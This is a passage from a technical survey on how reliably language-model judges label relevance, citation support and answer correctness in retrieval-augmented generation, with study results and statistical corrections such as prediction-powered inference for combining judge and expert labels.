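For another 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Exact agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to 0.57. The different questions could explain some of the rise, but seeing a label first would probably raise agreement on any questions through anchoring, because an assessor who hesitates between "partial" and "none" has little reason to change the label already on the screen.

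If the assessors would again have disagreed with 44% of the labels when working alone, they accepted about 37% of those labels. They seem to have accepted mainly borderline ones. Sentences that GPT-4o graded "partial" and the assessor graded "none" fell from 15.1% to 8.5% of all sentences. Those that GPT-4o graded "full" and the assessor graded "none" stayed at about 6%, so the assessors were still correcting the worst errors.

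Editing may also have improved some labels, since a person who missed a supporting phrase may find it after seeing the label "full support". But agreement rises whether or not the labels improve.

An experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives a clearer picture of anchoring by comparing two groups of crowd workers who tagged the same 200 quotes from community conversations about vaccines and health. One group saw tags suggested by a language model and the other saw none. Five people in each group tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

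| Reference labels | F1 of GPT-4's tags | F1 of Llama 3.1's tags |
|---|---|---|
| From workers who saw no suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From workers who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' tags were the same in both rows. Agreement among the workers rose too. Without suggestions, all five workers chose only 8% of GPT-4's tags, compared with 28% to 38% when they had seen them. High agreement between annotators therefore doesn't show that their labels are reliable if they all saw the same suggestions. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time, although those who saw them had an extra question to answer.

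These were crowd workers on a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less swayed. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a smaller effect when two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer. But that check began with 40 texts, and the labels had no written definitions. A team that needs the speed of editing a model's labels can have people label a random part of the sample blind, and calculate the judge's agreement from that part alone.

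### Support in the 2025 track

TREC scores full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the average score over the citations judged, and weighted recall is the average over all sentences, including those without a citation. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one sentence without a citation has a weighted precision of 1.5/2, or 0.75, and a weighted recall of 1.5/3, or 0.50.

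In 2024, ranking the runs by GPT-4o's labels gave much the same order as ranking them by the assessors' labels. On the 22 questions graded from scratch, tau was 0.88 for precision and 0.89 for recall. On the 14 questions with edited labels, tau was lower, at 0.79 and 0.82, even though the two sets of labels agreed more. This may be because averages over fewer questions are less stable.

The 2025 track replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, and assessors graded answers to 17 requests. Upadhyay and colleagues again report strong agreement on the ranking. For the ten runs with the highest weighted recall by the assessors' grades, tau calculated from the published scores is 0.82, compared with 0.51 for the relevance labels on the top ten search runs in the same track. The scores agree less closely than the rankings do.

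| Run | Weighted recall, assessors | Weighted recall, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| cru-ansR | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The model scored all five runs higher than the assessors did, but by very different amounts. The fourth run's score rose by 0.31, which moved it from 17th place to 6th. A developer using the model's labels to choose between that run and cru-ansR would have picked the wrong one.

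The first run had the best-supported answers by either set of labels. It also came last of the 20 runs whose content the assessors checked by hand, because its answers fully covered only 6% of the essential facts. Its name suggests that no language model wrote the answers. A system that copies sentences from its passages will have nearly perfect support whether or not it answers the question, so support scores need to be read together with a measure of content.

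### Comparing words with a reference answer

Comparing the system's answer with a reference answer is a common way to measure content. The oldest automatic check is exact match, which accepts only the same string of words. Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words (tokens are words or pieces of words):

> token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the system's answer + words in the reference)

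Token F1 compares two pieces of text, unlike the F1 of a judge's accept/reject decisions. Suppose the reference answer to the tulip question is "about 15 centimetres deep".

| System's answer | Shared words | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 30 centimetres deep" | 3 | 6/8 = 0.75 | No |
| "Six inches" | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| "Most gardeners plant tulip bulbs about 15 centimetres deep, or slightly deeper in sandy soil" | 4 | 8/19 = 0.42 | Yes |

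The wrong answer has the highest score because it differs from the reference only in the number, which determines whether the answer is correct. The second answer is a correct paraphrase but shares no words with the reference, and the third loses credit for its length. A rule that accepted every answer with a token F1 of at least 0.5 would accept only the wrong answer, so the rule's own F1 as a judge would be 0.

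Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge: Reassessing the Performance of LLMs in Extractive QA*, measured how much this matters. They used four datasets in which the answer usually appears word for word in a supplied text: Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Eight models answered the questions. Two of the researchers then marked 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect, with one person per question.

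| Method | Average correlation with the human marks |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1, accepted from 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) as judge | 0.85 |

Exact match did so badly partly because chat models write sentences. In one case the reference was "EPA" and the answer was "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)", which fails an exact match and has a token F1 of 0.4.

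The best judge's correlation varied with the type of answer. It was 1.00 for dates, 0.90 for numbers, 0.86 for names, 0.77 for places and 0.35 for jobs. Each question had eight answers, so the figure for dates is based on only two questions (16 answers) and the figure for jobs on only nine (72 answers).

The job questions are still informative because Ho and colleagues print some of the disagreements. In one, the reference answer listed a musician's professions as wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. The judge accepted "hip hop artist", which the researchers rejected as incomplete. Another question asked which profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". The judge accepted a list of five professions that included it, but the researchers rejected the list for saying too much. They also rejected "band director" for a man who "teaches and conducts" at a school, though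 the judge's acceptance seems fair.

### Voting between judges

A single judge can be erratic, and running three on every answer takes a lot of computation. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) tested a compromise that they later renamed CLEV. Two judges compare each answer with the reference, and a third votes only if they disagree. The first two were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and the third was GPT-3.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. The table gives each method's kappa with the majority vote of three graduate students, for answers that the same Llama model wrote.

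| Dataset | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The kappas for TriviaQA are low partly because most of the answers were correct, which raises chance agreement.

Two matching votes out of three are a majority, so the method always gives the same label as a full vote. If the first two judges disagree on 20% of answers, it needs an average of 2.2 judgements per answer instead of 3. The disagreement rate reached 44% on FreshQA, a set of questions about recent facts, so the method saved fewer judgements there.

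The third judge is not given answers that the first two both misjudge, so it cannot correct those errors. Such shared errors seem to have been rare here, since otherwise the vote could not have beaten its best individual judge by so much. They may be more common with stronger models, because Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of three leading 2026 models were closely correlated.

### Which errors are more common

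Relevance judges mostly accept too much, but judges that can see a reference answer often reject too much. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested several methods on answers to general-knowledge questions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references, and a third settled their disagreements.

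| Method | Average score for incorrect answers (ideally 0) | Average shortfall for correct answers (ideally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Judge with references, yes/no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Judge with references, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| FactForm, with references and looked-up facts | 0.07 | 0.08 |

For a yes/no method, the two columns approximate the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected. The yes/no judge rejected about a fifth of the correct answers, largely because the reference lists were incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the dataset are correct.

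FactForm, the paper's own method, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it contains a serious error. Otherwise the judge consults a note on the facts. The system writes this note from the question alone, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards evidence that supports it. This halved the number of correct answers rejected, but FactForm accepted more wrong answers than the yes/no judge did.

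*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on questions about statutes, reports a similar pattern. Two of the researchers checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers, using the official answers as a reference. The judge had wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, or about 3% of the incorrect ones, and wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, or about 15% of the correct ones. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official ones.

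The reference answer probably explains most of the contrast with relevance judges. A judge given the reference answer "15 centimetres" can see that a remark about drainage doesn't match it, whereas a relevance judge has to work out what an answer would look like.

Overly strict labels can also lead a system to withhold correct answers. Some systems withhold an answer when their confidence is low, and developers choose a formula for confidence by checking it against labelled answers. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose the formulas, but these labels had marked 42% of the correct answers as wrong. With a cut-off of 0.8, the chosen formulas withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the models' stated confidence did, and only 8 more wrong ones. The harm was smaller on a second set of questions and could have been due to chance.

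Judges of answers can also be lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on mathematics and reasoning problems, 60% to 65% of the best three judges' errors came from accepting a wrong solution. That share also depends on how many of the solutions were wrong, so it doesn't show how often the judges accepted a wrong solution.

### Which wrong answers get through

None of these studies counts false acceptances separately for wrong entity, wrong date and wrong scope, but the published examples include all three. GPT-4o's confusion of police with security specialists is an entity error, and the single profession in place of three is a scope error. Badshah and Sajjad give an example of a date error. The question was when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins, and the reference answer was 24 November 2024. A judge accepted "January 1, 2023" and explained that this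 matched the information provided.

The two dates were side by side and hard to miss, so the judge most likely relied on what it had learned in training, when the earlier game may well have been the latest. Relying on training can also make a judge too strict. Mistral rejected "Hermann Müller" as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, although the reference named him, on the grounds that he had been chancellor. Questions about recent events deserve a separate check because what a judge learned in training may be out of date.

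Language-model judges make few mistakes on simple factual questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found 98% agreement between a judge and one annotator on questions with a single answer, and 99.3% on questions with several.

Partial answers are harder to judge because a yes/no label can't represent them. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on company documents, scores each answer for correctness and completeness. An answer is correct if it broadly agrees with the reference and contradicts none of its facts or quantities. Completeness is the share of the reference's individual facts that the answer contains. "Hip hop artist" could count as correct but would be only one-third complete, and a developer can decide how much the missing professions matter.

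### Four evaluation libraries on business data

Many developers use ready-made libraries of RAG metrics instead of writing their own judge. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested four of these libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) at the telecoms company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about business documents, including 15 that the documents couldn't answer. A RAG system using GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and two specialists in language technology scored the answers from 1 to 5. The two specialists' scores had a correlation of 0.85.

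RAGChecker's metrics for answers came closest to the human scores, particularly its measure of how much of the expected information an answer contains. Metrics that compared an answer only with the retrieved passages matched the human scores poorly. METEOR, a word-matching measure from 2005, matched them surprisingly well. The margins of error were wide because there were only 96 questions, and Brabant advises against using the results to rank the libraries.

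RAGChecker's "claim recall" measures what the search found, not the system's answer, yet its correlation with answer quality was close to 0.7. Brabant suspects that it partly measures how easy the questions are. A metric that measured only how easy a question is would correlate with human scores, because systems do better on easy questions, but it would give every system the same score and so be useless for choosing between them. Brabant therefore recommends scoring at least two systems on the same questions and comparing the metric's scores with human scores within each question.

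*Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems*, by Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues, compares two systems at a Brazilian consulting company, using 50 real questions from consultants and reference answers by the company's own experts. The experts and Prometheus 2, a model trained to judge answers, scored the systems' answers from 1 to 5.

| | Answers by GPT-4o mini | Answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average score | 3.5 | 4.5 |
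| Prometheus 2's average score | 4.1 | 4.0 |

The judge gave the same score as the expert 66.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25, and the judge missed a full-point difference between the systems. It did better when it chose between the two answers to a question. It picked Gemini's answer 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the experts.

Newer judges may do better on company data. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), GPT-5's correctness scores for 40 answers had a weighted kappa of 0.70 with manual labels. The paper still recommends human validation.

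## Using expert labels to train a judge or correct its scores

A developer can use expert labels to train a judge, or to estimate how far off a judge's scores are and adjust them, as well as to test a judge or guide the wording of its prompt.

### A classifier trained on one expert's labels

*Analysis of Automated Document Relevance Annotation for Information Retrieval* (Correia, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared trained classifiers with language models on daily drilling reports from the oil and gas industry. Two domain experts labelled the same 5,066 query-report pairs, about 108 for each of 47 queries, and one expert's labels served as the reference. The researchers trained small classifiers on four-fifths of the reference labels at a time and tested them on the rest. The two language models got no labels, and newer models have since replaced both.

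| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Best classifier | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, prompt with drilling knowledge | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, general prompt | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini, general prompt | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompt with drilling knowledge | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The classifier was trained on the reference expert's labels and scored against that same expert's labels, so having a higher F1 than the second expert doesn't show that it judges drilling reports better. Its kappa with the second expert was 0.67, slightly below the 0.70 between the two experts.

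The classifier had also seen other labels for the same queries. On queries it had not seen, its best F1 was 0.674, compared with 0.671 for GPT-4o. The researchers tried more than 120 configurations, so picking the best one could easily account for a lead that small. The expert's labels greatly improved results on the queries they covered but hardly helped on others.

The cut-off probably explains part of the language models' low precision. The study counted every grade above 0 as relevant, and its general prompt gives grade 1 to reports that don't match the query but contain "associated information". A model that followed this definition would accept many loosely related reports. A higher cut-off for the models' grades might have narrowed the gap.

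Correia and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's labels favoured a search system built on an embedding model from OpenAI, the company that makes GPT-4o. The table shows the share of each system's first ten results that each labeller accepted. Both models received the prompt with drilling knowledge.

| Search system | Reference expert | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
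| mContriever | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| BGE | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| ColBERT | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The OpenAI system overtakes BGE under GPT-4o's labels. Correia and colleagues attribute this to shared technology, but missing labels could produce the same result. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o mini accepted about 85% of the pairs it saw, so the last column mostly reflects how many of each system's results had labels. If unlabelled reports counted as irrelevant, as is usual, nearly all of the OpenAI system's top results had labels, but only about three-quarters of BGE's and just over half of ColBERT's. In that case, a lenient judge would lift the OpenAI system above BGE whatever technology the two systems used.

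The classifier was also too lenient when the researchers ran it on the whole collection. An expert checked 111 of its labels and found that all the labels on high-ranking reports were correct, but only 69% of the low-ranking reports it had accepted were relevant.

### One small judge per question

If labels mainly help with the questions they cover, a developer could train a separate judge for each question. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues did this for TREC questions in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025). They started from monoT5, a small ranking model, and trained a set of extra weights for each question on a single assessor's labels. They wanted each judge to imitate that assessor as closely as possible so that it could label passages the assessor never read.

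On the 2020 web passages, Krippendorff's alpha between these judges and the assessors was 0.81 with 64 labels per question and 0.88 with 256. Five prompted language models, including GPT-4o, scored between 0.32 and 0.58. The small judges' rankings of search systems also matched the assessors' rankings more closely. On nDCG over the first 50 results, the average rank correlation within a question (Spearman's rho) was 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 for the prompted models. Over the first ten results, the difference was smaller and often not statistically significant. Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 labels per question.

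The alphas overstate how well these judges would do in a RAG system. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), which rechecked the published labels, points out that the yes/no figures count grade 1 as relevant, the easiest cut-off for a judge. The share of relevant passages in the test also ranged from 0% to 100% across questions, so a judge could raise its alpha by learning roughly what share to accept for each question. On the 28 questions with more than 50 relevant passages, alpha for the 64-label judges was 0.68.

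A judge trained on one question can't label passages for another, so it can't help with a question a user has just typed. Gienapp and colleagues also warn against building such a judge into a search system, because the system would then be learning from its own test.

### Programs that label passages

Agichtein and colleagues tested ExecJudges, a method in which a language model writes programs that serve as the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 receives a question, TREC's grade definitions and a few graded passages for other questions, then writes three short programs that look for words, phrases, dates and numbers. For each passage, each program checks whether it is on the subject, whether it contains some answer, whether it contains an exact answer and whether it is mainly about the question. A fixed formula converts the four results into a grade, and the final label is the average of the three programs'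 grades, rounded down.

One program, written for the question of when the Salvation Army was founded, checks for 1865 or 1878 in a sentence about founding. Writing the programs costs 17 to 49 cents per question, and they can then label any number of passages without further calls to the model.

The table shows results for the programs with and without 16 expert labels for the question. It also includes Claude Sonnet 5.5 reading one passage at a time, and Gienapp and colleagues' method retrained on the same 16 labels. Each cell gives the 2019 figure, then the 2020 figure.

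| Judge | Grade 3 passages given a 0 | Grade 0 passages given a 2 or 3 | Alpha, four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, no labels | 26%, 28% | 4%, 5% | 0.61, 0.48 |
| Programs, 16 labels | 1%, 8% | 3%, 4% | 0.76, 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no labels | 24%, 17% | 4%, 5% | 0.58, 0.52 |
| Small trained judge, 16 labels | 1%, 6% | 7%, 10% | 0.71, 0.54 |

Without expert labels, the programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that NIST's assessors had given the highest. Sonnet made the same mistake almost as often on the 2019 data. Both graded slightly higher than the assessors on average, so a judge can be lenient overall and still give some of the best passages the lowest grade. A RAG system that used such a judge to filter passages would lose some of its most useful text.

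Four questions in each year accounted for at least 90% of these errors, and in 2021 the shares were only 2% for the programs and 0.1% for Sonnet. The most likely cause is that the judge and the assessor read those questions differently, since a generally strict judge would have made errors on more questions.

Labels help most with this kind of misunderstanding. One searcher wanted an example of what a family advocate does, and programs written without labels gave a 0 to a passage on the duties of a child advocate. The labelled passages included some on nurse and victim advocates that were graded 2, and programs written with those labels accepted the child advocate passage. Labels didn't help with a passage that explains cold bridging, where heat crosses the uninsulated parts of a wall, without using the term. Every program looked for the term, while Sonnet recognised the explanation.

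The small trained judge also stopped rejecting the best passages, but it accepted about twice as many irrelevant ones as Sonnet did. In some collections, over half of its training labels were "relevant", a far higher share than among the passages it then judged. The opposite imbalance also caused errors when Agichtein and colleagues gave the program writer 64 labels, nearly all of them "irrelevant". The resulting programs rejected too many passages and did worse than programs written with no labels.

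Getting sixteen labels spread evenly across the grades would also usually require labelling more than sixteen passages. The researchers could pick four passages of each grade only because the assessors had already graded everything. About 5% of the 2020 passages have a grade of 3, so finding four by random sampling would take about 80 labels. Labelling the top three keyword results instead changed alpha by no more than 0.03.

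The labels raised the programs' kappa from 0.53 to 0.59 and Sonnet's from 0.51 to 0.58 on the 2021 passages, using the usual yes/no cut-off. GPT-4o had reached 0.49 on the 2021 collection two years earlier. The sets of passages differ slightly, but a few well-chosen labels seem to have raised kappa more than two years of progress in the models did.

### Correcting the judge's average

A team that only wants to know how good its search is can leave the wrong labels alone and correct the average. In the earlier 200-pair table, the judge has a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.8375, and it calls 30% of the pairs relevant. The correction is

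> corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.30 + 0.8375 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.8375 − 1) = 0.1375 / 0.6875 = 0.20, the expert's share. It has to match, because the error rates come from the same 200 pairs. The formula becomes useful on pairs that no expert has read. If the judge accepts 37% of another system's results, the corrected share is 30%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The correction assumes that the expert labels are right and that the judge does better than chance, which keeps the denominator above zero. It also assumes that the judge has the same recall and specificity on the new results as on the labelled ones, though the share of relevant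 results can differ.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The judge's error rates come from only 40 relevant and 160 irrelevant pairs, and dividing by 0.6875 increases their uncertainty. Even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of new pairs, the 95% interval around 0.20 would be about 0.13 to 0.27. The expert's 200 labels alone give an interval of 0.14 to 0.26, so they are slightly more precise than the corrected judge for the system that the expert labelled.

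Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected score to beat a score from the same number of human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The correction saves labels mainly when a team reuses it on systems whose output no expert has labelled, but nobody has checked whether the judge's error rates stay the same on those systems.

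### When error rates differ between systems

In the earlier example of two search systems with different kinds of irrelevant results, the judge's scores were 29% for the better system (true value 30%) and 57% for the worse one (true value 20%). Correcting them gives 19% and 59%. The better system now appears to be 41 points behind instead of 28, because the correction divides by 0.6875, which widens every gap between systems, including false ones.

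Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which the judge marked answers instead of passages. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 for Gemma, which is close to chance, and 0.38 for Qwen.

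| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference (below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gives a wrong estimate with little uncertainty, and the separate correction gives an estimate too uncertain to be useful. Prediction-powered inference gets the direction of the difference right but overestimates its size.

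Fiedler advises researchers to estimate the judge's quality separately for each system and to treat a clear difference as a warning. This is sound advice, but finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that the judge is equally good on both systems. In the worked example, a specificity that is 0.05 lower on one system than on another would create a false gap of about 6 points. Measuring the difference in specificity to within 0.05 would take about 520 expert labels per system, which is enough to compare the systems directly. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judge's quality did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

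### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the error rates to be the same everywhere. An expert labels a random sample of the results of the system being scored, and the average error in that sample corrects the judge's average over all the results:

> estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (expert label − judge's label) over the labelled items

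Suppose the 200 pairs are a random sample from 10,000, and the judge labels 32% of the 10,000 as relevant. The share it labels relevant among the 200 is 10 percentage points too high, as calculated earlier, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 32 − 10 = 22%.

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, who brought the method to search evaluation, give the 95% interval as

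> estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / labelled items + variance of the judge's labels / all items)

Here the interval is 0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.15/200 + 0.22/10,000), or about 0.17 to 0.27. The expert's labels alone give an interval almost the same width. The judge makes so many mistakes that its errors vary almost as much as the expert's labels (0.15 against 0.16), so knowing the judge's average barely narrows the interval.

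A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge only partial weight:

> estimate = expert's average + weight × (judge's average over all items − judge's average over the labelled items)

The best weight is close to the covariance of the two sets of labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, which is 0.11/0.21, or 0.52. The estimate becomes 0.20 + 0.52 × (0.32 − 0.30) = 0.21, with an interval of about 0.17 to 0.26. An interval that narrow would take about 310 expert labels without the judge. If the judge is useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the expert's labels, so a bad judge does little harm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that PPI and a closely related method had less bias and more efficient intervals than the Rogan-Gladen correction across a wide range of settings.

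#### From ARES to current use

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) first applied PPI to evaluating RAG systems. Its judges were small models trained on questions and answers written by another language model, and PPI used 300 human labels to correct their scores. On real RAG systems, the confidence intervals for passage relevance averaged 7.4 points wide and contained the true value more than 95% of the time. After trying between 25 and 400 labels, Saad-Falcon and colleagues concluded that the method needs at least 150.

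In the main test, 300 labels did better than 1,350 labels spread over nine systems. But the systems were artificial and mixed the same kinds of good and bad examples in different proportions, so the judge's error rates should have barely differed between them. Those rates may differ more between real search systems, which return different kinds of irrelevant passages.

PPI needs expert labels from each system it scores, even if the judge's error rates are the same across systems. The judge in the worked example needs a correction of −0.10 for a system with 20% relevant results but only −0.07 for one with 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it remains correct when only the share of relevant results changes. For comparing search systems, PPI with separate labels for each system is safer because the judge's error rates are likely to change too.

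In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used PPI to choose between versions of an Amazon shopping search in India. Many customers there mix Hindi and English, and the team wanted to know whether rewriting their queries with a language model would help. People labelled the top four results for 100 queries, and a language model labelled the top four for another 8,400. One of two rewriting prompts did better than the existing search in the PPI estimates. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that the labelling took two hours and that a live test confirmed the choice, with daily sales about 4% higher.

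On a public shopping dataset, adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model since replaced, to 30 labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would. The gain is uncertain, because each standard error comes from only 50 random samples, and one configuration with 60,000 machine-labelled queries showed no gain. The test also left out products that people had labelled as substitutes or complements, which are like passages that are on the right topic but don't answer the question. The judge therefore had an easier task than it would in most RAG systems.

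### How many expert labels to collect

The number of expert labels needed depends on how precise the score has to be. The table shows the PPI++ calculation for the worked example, in which 20% of results are relevant and the judge has labelled 10,000 pairs.

| Margin of error (95%) | Expert labels without the judge | Expert labels with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 60 | 40 |
| ±5 points | 250 | 160 |
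| ±3 points | 680 | 450 |

Using the judge saves about a third of the expert labels at every level. With a large number of judge labels, the saving is the square of the correlation between the judge's labels and the expert's. That correlation is 0.6 here. If only 5% of results were relevant and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the saving would be 14%. A judge therefore saves the smallest share of expert work when relevant passages are rare, which is also when experts have to read the most to find them.

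Comparing two systems takes more expert labels than scoring one. Measuring the gap between them to within 5 points requires about 320 labels per system, or fewer if both systems answer the same questions and their scores rise and fall together. When several passages come from each question, the calculation should use one score per question, as Oosterhuis and colleagues do, and the sample size is then the number of labelled questions.

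Training a separate judge for each question takes far more labels. At 100 to 200 labels per question, a test with 50 questions needs 5,000 to 10,000. That makes sense for a shared collection that many teams will use for years, but a company comparing two versions of its own search needs only a few hundred labels.

The labels used to correct a judge must also differ from those used to train it or shape its prompt. Agichtein and colleagues had the model revise its programs using the errors they made on the 16 labelled passages. The error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but alpha on other passages changed by at most 0.006. A correction based on the 16 passages would have greatly overestimated the judge's accuracy.
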